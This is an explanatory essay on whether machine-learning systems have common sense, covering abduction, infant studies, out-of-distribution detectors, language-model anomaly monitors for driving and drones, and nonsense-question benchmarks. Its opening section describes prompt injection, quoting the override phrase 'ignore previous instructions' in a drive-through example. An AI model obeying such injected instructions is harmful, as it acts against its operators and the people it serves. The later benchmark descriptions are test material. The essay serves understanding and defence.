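# Common sense in machine-learning systems, and whether human review can supply it

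## What common sense does, and the argument that machines lack it

Common sense is the ability to use everyday knowledge to reach practical goals, especially when something unexpected happens. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s, and some think its absence explains why otherwise capable systems make mistakes that almost no person would make. The problem has become more pressing as companies and governments let such systems answer customers, handle records and carry out whole tasks with little human attention to each step.

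Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses. Schneier and Raghavan, who write on computer security, attribute this partly to an "interruption reflex", which makes people stop acting automatically and think again when something feels off. They argue that language models, the programs behind chatbots, lack this reflex and are therefore open to prompt injection, in which someone words an input so that a model does something its makers meant to prevent. A chatbot will say no if asked whether a fast-food worker should give all the money to a customer, yet it can fail to apply that answer when the request comes in the middle of an order. Schneier and Raghavan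 also repeat a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that would have made a human worker laugh. They rely on examples like these, give no failure rates, and describe the models of January 2026.

### Knowing facts and using them in time

Brachman and Levesque come from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how a program can store facts and reason with them. Their *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2022) defines common sense as an ability to make effective use of everyday knowledge gained from experience, and the sharp distinction between this ability and the knowledge itself is central to their account. Someone who can say whether a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow knows a fact. But when we tell people to use common sense, we want them to apply what they know in deciding what to do next,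 or in interpreting something odd that has just happened.

Most of a day consists of routines, such as brushing teeth or driving to work, that people carry out with hardly any thought. Brachman and Levesque hold that common sense comes into play when something unusual breaks the routine. In their account, people first make a quick, plausible guess at what is going on or what to do, and turn to slower analysis only if the guess fails. They think earlier AI research did not address how a mind detects that it needs common sense, or how it picks the relevant knowledge out of everything it knows.

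That research had concentrated on the facts. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the advice taker. People would tell it things in sentences of formal logic, and it would draw conclusions and act on them. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it worked out by itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew and what people told it. He proposed the advice taker partly because the learning programs of the time could improve only in ways "anticipated by the programmer". Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, could adjust how heavily it weighed the features of a position, but no foreseeable method would have let it discover an abstract principle of play. Cyc, the longest-running project in AI, recorded facts on a much larger scale. Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered things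 that everybody knows and nobody bothers to say, such as that dead people stay dead, or that you have to be near an object to pick it up. Cyc came to hold millions of these items, and by 2019 it had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules to combine them. Brachman and Levesque value this work but compare the result to a calculator, because a user chooses the question and the program has no situation or goals of its own in which the answer would matter. They think Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank came closer by storing patterns from past experience instead of general truths, though their work also lacked a mechanism for retrieving the right pattern at the right time.

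### Noticing, asking why and acting

In *Machines Like Us*, Brachman and Levesque imagine a self-driving car on its way to collect a grocery order. A traffic light sticks on red, and the car waits there indefinitely, although it can avoid obstacles, keep to its lane and calculate routes. In a review of the book, Kautz (2023) describes what a driver with common sense would do after five minutes at the light. If the signal is simply broken, the driver can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. If it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the street has more likely been closed for a parade, in which case crossing a block away will not work either, and the driver needs a route that avoids the parade altogether or a different shop.

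The driver notices, asks why and then acts. Noticing means registering an anomaly, which is any input, result or situation that is not normal for the task, such as a light that has stayed red for too long. Asking why means looking for the anomaly's cause. Acting means changing course because of what the search turned up. Failure at any step is enough to spoil the outcome, and the failures look different from outside. One driver never registers that five minutes is too long. Another registers it but turns into the next street without wondering about the band. A third works out that there is a parade but keeps waiting. When researchers apply these words to a machine, they are describing its behavior, such as whether it flags a strange figure or runs a further check, and they need not assume that it experiences anything.

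Of the three steps, asking why has the longest history in philosophy. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician, called it abduction and spent some fifty years on it. Douven (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, gives Peirce's pattern of reasoning, which in slightly altered words runs:

1. We observe a fact C that surprises us.
2. Were A true, C would be just what we should expect.
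3. We therefore have some reason to suspect A.

In the traffic light example, C is the light staying red for five minutes, and A is the explanation, either a broken signal or a parade. The pattern only gives the driver a reason to suspect A. In Peirce's account, testing comes afterwards, when one deduces what else would be true if A were true and then checks whether it is. For example, a driver who suspects a parade can listen for the band.

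Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the pattern cannot be how anyone arrives at a new idea, since A already appears in the second line, so somebody must think of the parade before reasoning about it. He also rejected the view that abduction selects which existing ideas are worth testing, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact. Douven replies that it is much easier for a hypothesis to imply a fact than to explain it satisfactorily, and that perhaps only a handful do the latter. Kautz, writing as an engineer, raises the same difficulty. He says that any failed expectation has an unlimited number of possible explanations, so a machine needs some general way of telling which are likely, and he finds the reasoning methods in Brachman and Levesque's book inadequate for this.

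Asking why therefore involves thinking of possible explanations, choosing one and checking it, and a system may manage the first step without the others. This matters especially for language models, which produce explanations so readily that a fluent one is weak evidence that the model has investigated anything. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that making a model double-check its own work prevents some errors, but that a model can also make up an explanation that sounds plausible but is ridiculous.

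### How reliably people do it

The habit appears before speech. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an object that behaved normally or one that seemed to break the laws of physics, for example by passing through a solid wall. The infants learned more effectively about the objects that seemed to break these laws, and explored them more. They tended to bang a toy they had seen pass through a wall and to drop one they had seen float in mid-air, which Aimee Stahl described to Smithsonian Magazine as hypothesis testing of the kind that scientists do.

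Surprise might instead just make infants more active, or they might be trying to make the odd event happen again. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) tested these possibilities. In the first experiment, 46 infants watched a toy truck or a ball roll down a ramp and disappear behind a screen, towards a wall whose top they could see. When the experimenter lifted the screen, the object was either in front of the wall or, impossibly, beyond it. Each infant then had 30 seconds with that object and a new one, and those who had seen the impossible outcome explored the familiar object more. In the second experiment, infants saw the impossible outcome and then saw that the wall had a large hole in it, and their extra interest in the object disappeared. A third experiment gave the same result with new infants, and the longer an infant had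 looked at the hole, the less attention it paid to the object afterwards. The hole should have made no difference if surprise merely aroused the infants, so a search for a cause is the better explanation. The evidence is still limited to a few seconds of looking and touching and a single kind of physical event. Perez and Feigenson also cite an earlier study in which 12-month-olds could use information given before a surprising event but not the same information given after it.

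Adults overlook anomalies that they know enough to detect. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this "Moses illusion", in which people miss a question's false premise. In the original study, participants gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time to questions whose subject they knew, even though the experimenters had warned them that some questions might be unanswerable.

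Speckmann and Unkelbach then made the error easier to avoid. They gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of them with a false premise, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. The students still gave the wrong answer to an average of 9.7 of the 20 faulty questions, or 49%. They chose "can't say" for 7.9 of them, and mistakenly for 2.1 of the 20 sound questions. Some of the wrong answers may reflect ignorance, since this experiment did not test what each student knew, and a separate group could supply the key name only 69.7% of the time. Later experiments in the series added money for right answers and losses for wrong ones, which reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort is a poor explanation. A more promising one is that people compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and answer if the match is close enough. That fits the original study, in which the illusion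 disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses. Errors in ordinary work tend to be closer to the truth than that, so people are more likely to miss them.

A social setting can suppress the habit altogether. For at least ten years from 1994, a man telephoned restaurants and shops in the United States, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. More than 70 such calls were reported in 30 states. Schneier and Raghavan mention the hoax as proof that human defences are imperfect. They say that people weigh what they see and hear against who is asking and what is proper in their role, and that an order from a superior can override the rules. In one case, at a McDonald's in Kentucky in 2004, the deception lasted three and a half hours. A cook noticed that something was wrong and refused to do as the caller asked, but left the room and took no further action. Much later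 a maintenance man also refused, and the assistant manager became suspicious and telephoned her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line. The boss had been asleep, and the hoax ended. Anyone involved could have made that call hours earlier, but until then nobody had checked the caller's story.

So people are a real but uneven standard of comparison. These findings do not cover people whose job is to watch a machine, who make errors of their own.

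### Trained models, agents and two kinds of supervision

Unlike the advice taker and Cyc, the systems now in question are trained models, programs that get their behaviour from examples instead of from knowledge someone wrote down for them. Their makers write a learning procedure that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples well. A model that sorts photographs, for example, learns from labelled photographs, and nobody writes code describing what a dog looks like. Because the examples determine what a model does well, it can do poorly on inputs unlike them, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Schneier and Raghavan make the related complaint that training in general aims at the average case, while security depends on the extreme ones.

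A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as databases, browsers and code. A lapse in common sense, such as missing an anomaly, can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because a person may read and reject a chatbot's bad answer, while an agent may send a payment or delete a file and then base its next step on the mistake.

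People who say that AI needs human supervision can mean either human review or a training signal. In human review, a person checks a model's outputs or actions before or after they take effect. A common form is escalation, where the model passes a case to a person for a decision, much as a cashier calls the manager. A training signal consists of the examples, ratings or rewards from which a model learns. Schneier and Sanders describe a well-known version, reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people give a thumbs-up to the responses they like and training makes similar responses more frequent. Human review settles one case at a time and requires somebody to be present, whereas a training signal changes how the model behaves in every later case, including those that no person will ever see. Much of the disagreement about common sense is over how far a training signal can replace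 human review.

### The argument in four steps

Those who conclude that people must watch over learned systems, and who worry about whether people can, rely on a chain of reasoning with four steps:

1. Learned systems do not notice anomalies and ask why.
2. Designers cannot list every anomaly in advance.
3. So people must supply the judgement.
4. But people cannot do so at the volume at which machines work.

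Different writers assert different steps of the argument. Schneier and Raghavan assert the first for language models. Brachman and Levesque assert it for AI in general, because they think systems trained on data are brittle, failing on cases just outside their expertise with nothing to fall back on. Schneier and Sanders add that a person who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know" when asked about it, whereas a language model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Unlike claims about logic, these claims can go out of date as models change, and Brachman and Levesque wrote before ChatGPT existed. The first step also treats noticing and asking why as one ability, although a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

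The second step has the firmest support. Schneier and Raghavan say that companies can block each prompt injection technique once it is discovered, but that an "endless array" of others remains. Kautz similarly argues that if a system with hand-written common sense can't reason with probabilities, its designers must write rules to choose between competing explanations under every possible condition, and the number of rules becomes astronomical. Brachman says in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* that people quite often face situations they have never met before. But people have no list of anomalies either. They get by, to the extent that they do, with a general habit, and the second step does not by itself show that a machine could not have one too.

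For the third step, Schneier and Raghavan recommend training a drive-through agent narrowly on the language of ordering food and having it escalate everything else to a manager. They argue that an agent can have only two of the three qualities fast, smart and secure, and that a restaurant should give up smart. Several governments have taken the third step in law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. But someone can accept the first two steps and reach a different conclusion. Brachman and Levesque want researchers to build common sense into machines, and think no system that purports to be autonomous should go into use without it. Schneier and Sanders would confine AI systems to decisions that suit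 their actual abilities.

The fourth step is older than nearly all the systems it now concerns. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can escape human control just by being faster than people, even if they are not more intelligent. People may understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees after the car has hit something. If Wiener is right, the third and fourth steps together describe a need that nobody can meet. The manager at the drive-through can deal with escalated orders as long as strange orders are rare and the agent recognises them as strange. The second of these conditions returns to the problem in the first step, because an agent that does not notice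 anomalies will not escalate them.

The opposing view is that the habit can be trained, and some of the critics' own statements support it. Schneier and Raghavan call language models' overconfidence and eagerness to please "training choices", and they class the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency. They think only resistance to prompt injection requires fundamental scientific advances, though they admit that nobody knows how much of the trouble is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. Schneier and Sanders suggest using human ratings to penalise a model more heavily for mistakes that people find unintelligible, which would at least make its errors easier to anticipate. Kautz hopes researchers will use probability and machine learning to take up the problems that hand-written rules could not solve. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep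 learning, expects improvement to come instead from AI systems that have a physical presence and "world models", internal representations of how their surroundings behave.

These proposals don't require a list of every anomaly, but they do require that a model trained to pause over the anomalies its trainers thought of will also pause over others. If it does, the second step becomes much weaker, and people can reserve their attention for the cases the model refers to them. Otherwise, training has the same limitation as a list, because it covers only the anomalies the trainers thought of.

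## Why a trained model gives no warning on unfamiliar inputs, and detectors that add one

A model can flag an anomaly only if some part of its calculations comes out differently for anomalies than for familiar inputs. This is easiest to check in a classifier, a model that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, a cat-and-dog classifier returns "cat" or "dog" with a percentage attached, rather than an error, and the percentage can be as high as for a real cat or dog.

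### Where the confidence comes from

A classifier first computes a score for each class, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into percentages. If there are n classes with scores s₁ to sₙ, the model's confidence in class k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where exp(s) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Every exponential is positive, and dividing by their total makes the results add up to exactly 100%. The formula has no share for "none of these", so the aeroplane gets the same 100% as a cat would, divided between the same two classes. An even split would at least hint that something was wrong. Ordinary training does nothing to produce one, because every training example belongs to a class on the list and training rewards confidence in the right class.

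A simple model might separate cats from dogs by weight alone. Its input is the animal's weight in kilograms minus 10, its score for "dog" is 0.1 times that input, and its score for "cat" is always 0. For a 30-kilogram animal, the input is 20 and the dog score is 2, so the model's confidence in "dog" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or 88%. For a 110-kilogram pig, the input is 100 and the dog score is 10, so the confidence in "dog" rises to over 99.99%. The model has learned a dividing line between cats and dogs, and its confidence increases with distance from that line, even at weights where there were no training examples.

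Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks does the same. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, every class score is a linear function of the input, much as in the pig example. If we multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate gains a growing lead over the others and its confidence approaches 100%. Stated exactly, for almost every input x and every ε above zero, there is a multiplier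 α and a class k such that the network's confidence in k at αx is at least 1 − ε. The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in the region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

Two common remedies fail here. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax only means that the input must be further away before the confidence becomes extreme. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help, because its confidence in these cases is high. The problem comes from the network's design rather than from classification itself. Hein and colleagues show that an older design, the radial basis function network, computes its scores from the input's closeness to stored training examples. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the confidence evens out across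 the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) likewise proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so photographs do not meet this condition, and Hein and colleagues say that their result does not apply directly to images. For photographs, the evidence comes from experiments.

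### Turning a score into an alarm

Researchers have tried to supply the missing warning with detectors, which compute a single number for each input and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the highest class probability, the largest of the pₖ above, and flags an input when it is low. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", which look like nothing in particular to a person but still get a confident label. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel soon afterwards proposed this detector as a baseline. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still highly competitive.

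Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the same 88% as scores of 12 and 10, although the second pair might mean that the input contains far more of what the network looks for. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020, which keeps this information. Apart from a change of sign, it is

log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

This value is about 2.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second, and a detector flags inputs with low values. Such a detector would not help with the pig, whose value of 10 makes it look more familiar than the dog.

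Other detectors ignore the scores and use features, the long list of numbers that a network computes just before the scores to summarise what the input contains. They measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples, usually with the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here z is the list of features, μₖ is the average list for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary, separately and together. Dividing by Σ in effect measures distance in units of normal variation, so a small deviation counts for a lot in a feature that varies little. The detector flags an input if its distance to the nearest class is large.

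Designers seldom have a representative set of unfamiliar inputs, so they usually set the threshold using normal ones. They compute the detector's number for a collection of normal inputs and choose the threshold that lets 95% of them pass. The detector will then flag about 5% of similar normal inputs, which are false alarms. This procedure does not control the rate of misses, which are unfamiliar inputs that pass unflagged.

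Researchers report misses with the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, but papers define it in different ways. Li and colleagues use "positive" for an input accepted as normal, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when 95% of normal ones are. Other papers treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input looks more normal to the detector than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold in use.

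### What the detectors respond to

Li and colleagues compared 14 image classifiers whose normal data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, detectors based on the class scores let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment will fix this, because the detectors measure the wrong quantity. Score-based detectors measure whether the model is undecided between its classes, and feature-based detectors measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input is of a kind that the training data lacked.

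A model's confidence can be low on ordinary images and high on unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk with a lamp on it is ordinary, but the model divides its confidence between "desk" and "lamp". When Li and colleagues tested whether score-based detectors could distinguish ImageNet pictures with several valid labels from unfamiliar pictures, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as it was about normal pictures, and the detectors did about as well as chance on them.

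The results for text are similar. BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96% of familiar pairs. But the detectors accepted more than 90% of pairs from two other collections. One collection poses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its pairs may do little harm. The other consists of questions and possible answers, which the task was not designed for.

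A simpler failure occurs when the network has not learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not learned how cats differ from dogs, because it didn't need to know that to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so its features for the two animals largely overlapped. Larger models trained on more data do better, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the largest model's features for both normal and unfamiliar images, an advantage no detector has in practice, and its AUROC on a hard test was still more than five points below perfect.

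Another explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. This accounts for both the successes and the failures. According to *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), most earlier methods for finding anomalies in images with deep networks rest on this hypothesis. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs has features that respond to things like fur and muzzles. An aeroplane activates few of them, so the scores are low and the detector raises an alarm, although no feature has responded to the wings. The infants in Perez and Feigenson's experiments went further, turning to the surprising object itself and exploring it.

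If the hypothesis is right, some of a detector's mistakes are predictable. It may raise a false alarm for a dog half hidden behind a sofa, because the image activates fewer dog features. If a dog sits beside an unfamiliar machine, the detector will miss the machine because the dog still activates all the dog features. The detector is also likely to miss new things that closely resemble old ones, a problem that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

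*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* proposes a second signal, based on the parts of an image that the known features don't explain. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) keeps the familiarity signal but scores each object in an image separately before combining the scores. That should make it harder for a familiar object to hide a new one.

### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector can guarantee better results than chance unless its designers assume something about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Any useful detector has to accept some inputs as normal, and without such an assumption, the unfamiliar inputs could be exactly the ones it accepts.

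They studied generative models, which learn how probable each input is. A detector could use such a model to flag improbable inputs, but these models have rated images from other collections as more probable than images from the collection they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models' estimates, but Li and colleagues argue that even perfect estimates would not be enough. Suppose normal readings cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2. A perfect model of the normal readings rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although the unfamiliar source almost never produces a reading of −2. Flagging only high numbers would work better, but choosing that rule requires knowing in advance where the unfamiliar readings lie.

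Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends their answer. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on normal examples, approaches the best achievable error as the examples accumulate, in every situation under consideration. No algorithm does this when normal and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. If overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a basic type, only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues also find favourable cases, notably images whose content and style differ clearly from the normal ones, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

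Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They agree that assuming only that normal and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap is not enough, and their proof refutes a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But a detector can be learned if the two kinds of input are known to be at least a certain distance apart. It can accept anything within that distance of a normal example it already has, because no unfamiliar input can be so close. As examples accumulate, the accepted area grows to cover nearly all normal inputs. If the normal inputs also occupy a region of limited size, we can say in advance how many examples will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have convenient properties like these. Success on such tests is therefore weak evidence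 that a detector will catch anomalies close to normal cases, which people also tend to miss in ordinary work.

Researchers also study how detectors should be tested. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to cues about which dataset an image came from. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a benchmark from ImageNet's own validation images, which should make those cues less useful. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. A detector based on how common the craft's current state was did best on stuck controls, while a different one did best when the craft began to respond differently to its controls, though with some delay. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that different situations need different detectors.

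Designers can also supply the missing assumption by showing a model some examples of anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers to teach it a third class for everything else. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the third class, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in that class. This suggests that a model trained to pause over some anomalies may not pause over others, though this network had learned about far fewer things than a language model has.

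### Familiar parts in an odd combination

A Tesla was once driving behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, and the Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses the incident to define a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things. Such a case gives the detectors described so far little to detect, because the car correctly identified the traffic lights, and both trucks and traffic lights are common on roads.

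*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) states the definition formally. Let R(a, b) be the relation between two objects in a scene, and let C be the set of relations that belong on a road. The scene is anomalous if it contains any pair of objects whose relation is not in C. In the truck example, that relation is "carried on". Nobody can write out C in full, and attempts to write common sense by hand failed for the same reason. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about trucks, traffic lights and much else, so it may be able to judge a relation without a list.

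Elhafsi and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a short description, and OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 reasoned step by step about whether anything in it might confuse the car. The scenes included stop signs printed on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. The model caught 92% of 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. Detection based on the uncertainty of the car's own object detector, measured with SCOD, caught 30% of the anomalies, and detection based on the Mahalanobis distance caught 48%.

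The scoring was generous in that a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch. The 22% false alarm rate would also be hard to tolerate, since at two checks a second it means about 26 false alarms a minute. Most of the errors began with the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies with a false alarm rate of 8%.

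The language model could not replace the older methods, however. A wrong description of a scene gives no sign of the error if it is plausible, so the language model caught 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to look like a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and only 16% of harmless ones. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object present, often for no reason that anyone could identify. A monitor that flags what would confuse a person will not predict such failures.

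### Checking fast enough to matter

A language model that reasons at length may be too slow for a moving vehicle. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore split the work in two. The fast part uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for a text or image so that similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores embeddings of scenes from earlier, uneventful operation, compares each new scene with them, and raises an alarm if even the closest matches are too different. This method also measures distance in feature space, but the features come from a model trained on data about far more than roads.

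The table gives results from their tests on simulated driving scenes.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |
| SCOD | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-4, given a text description | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, given the image and reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| Embeddings of a text description (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings of the image (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
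| Embeddings of the image, with stored scenes from other routes only | 99% | 57% |

The result in the best row depends on correct descriptions of the objects, which Sinha and colleagues took from the simulator. The last row shows a problem with the whole approach: the detector responds partly to what scenes look like, not only to what they mean. When the stored scenes came only from other routes, it treated ordinary differences in scenery as anomalies and flagged more than half of all normal observations.

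After an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the robot should carry on or switch to a safe alternative, such as landing elsewhere. While the model decides, the controller follows a path that keeps the alternatives open, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this method always brought the drone to the place the language model had chosen, compared with 15% of flights when planning began only after the alarm. In a test of the decisions themselves, based on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 reasoning step by step chose a safe alternative in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones.

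In a flight with a real drone, the fast check flagged a keyboard on the ground, the language model classified it as irrelevant, and the drone landed as planned. The system detects anomalies and responds to them, but it assesses only whether they are dangerous, not how they got there.

Brusnicki and colleagues used photographs of real roads instead of simulators, and asked each model whether the traffic scene was anomalous, yes or no. GPT-5 caught 77% of the anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 38%. When the Claude model flagged a scene, it was right 95% of the time, so its low figure reflects a high threshold for calling a scene anomalous more than random error. A yes-or-no question leaves each model to apply its own threshold. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

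The wording of the prompt also affects how many anomalies a model catches. Brusnicki and colleagues had an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather in turn before giving a verdict, and the share of anomalies it caught rose from 62% to 90%. They then used this procedure to label images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a much smaller model on them. The smaller model went from catching 48% of anomalies to 91%, and took less than a tenth of a second per image. Its training and test images came from the same collection, though, so we don't know whether it would do as well on other kinds of anomalies.

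Interpreting a scene correctly does not settle what the car should do. It should drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard, but driving over a charged fire hose because it resembles debris is dangerous. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the car's response. A model that handles both images and text receives a video clip with the outcome cut off and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 85 of 110 wrong responses, compared with 59 when the same model judged the video directly. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 among the 125 clips of correct driving.

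In a version of the test where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. Half of the errors in that version came from one group of scenes, built around a mural on the road, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere. The monitor also took a median of 47 seconds per clip, so it can review a recorded drive but cannot prevent an accident. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 650 metres in that time. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tackles the delay by restricting a smaller model to a one-word answer, "Normal" or "Anomaly".

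## Whether language models notice that a question is wrong

For a chatbot, the anomaly may be the question itself. In 2022 people often complained that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, gave realistic-sounding answers to nonsense. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* describes a remedy from a user of the forum LessWrong, who began by telling the model to reply "yo be real" to any nonsense question. The user claimed that GPT-3 could then often tell sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that it was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would also reply "yo be real" to a sensible question on an obscure subject. Image detectors that respond to a lack of familiar features have the same weakness. To rule it out, a test must include unusual but sensible questions as well as wrong ones.

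Researchers have since tested models with pure nonsense, with familiar puzzles in which a detail has changed, and with easy questions repeated many times.

### Nonsense in professional language

Peter Gostev's test BullshitBench contains 100 questions that combine real technical terms into something meaningless. They cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use 13 techniques to sound plausible. In one example from AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, the model must work out how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

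Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every answer. Green means the tested model called the question incoherent and declined to go along with it. Amber means it pointed out a problem but still worked within the premise, and red means it answered confidently as if the question made sense.

Arena, which publishes comparisons of language models, reports results for 88 configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of green answers, at 91%, and GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large had the lowest, at 2%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%, although it is larger than the Qwen model.

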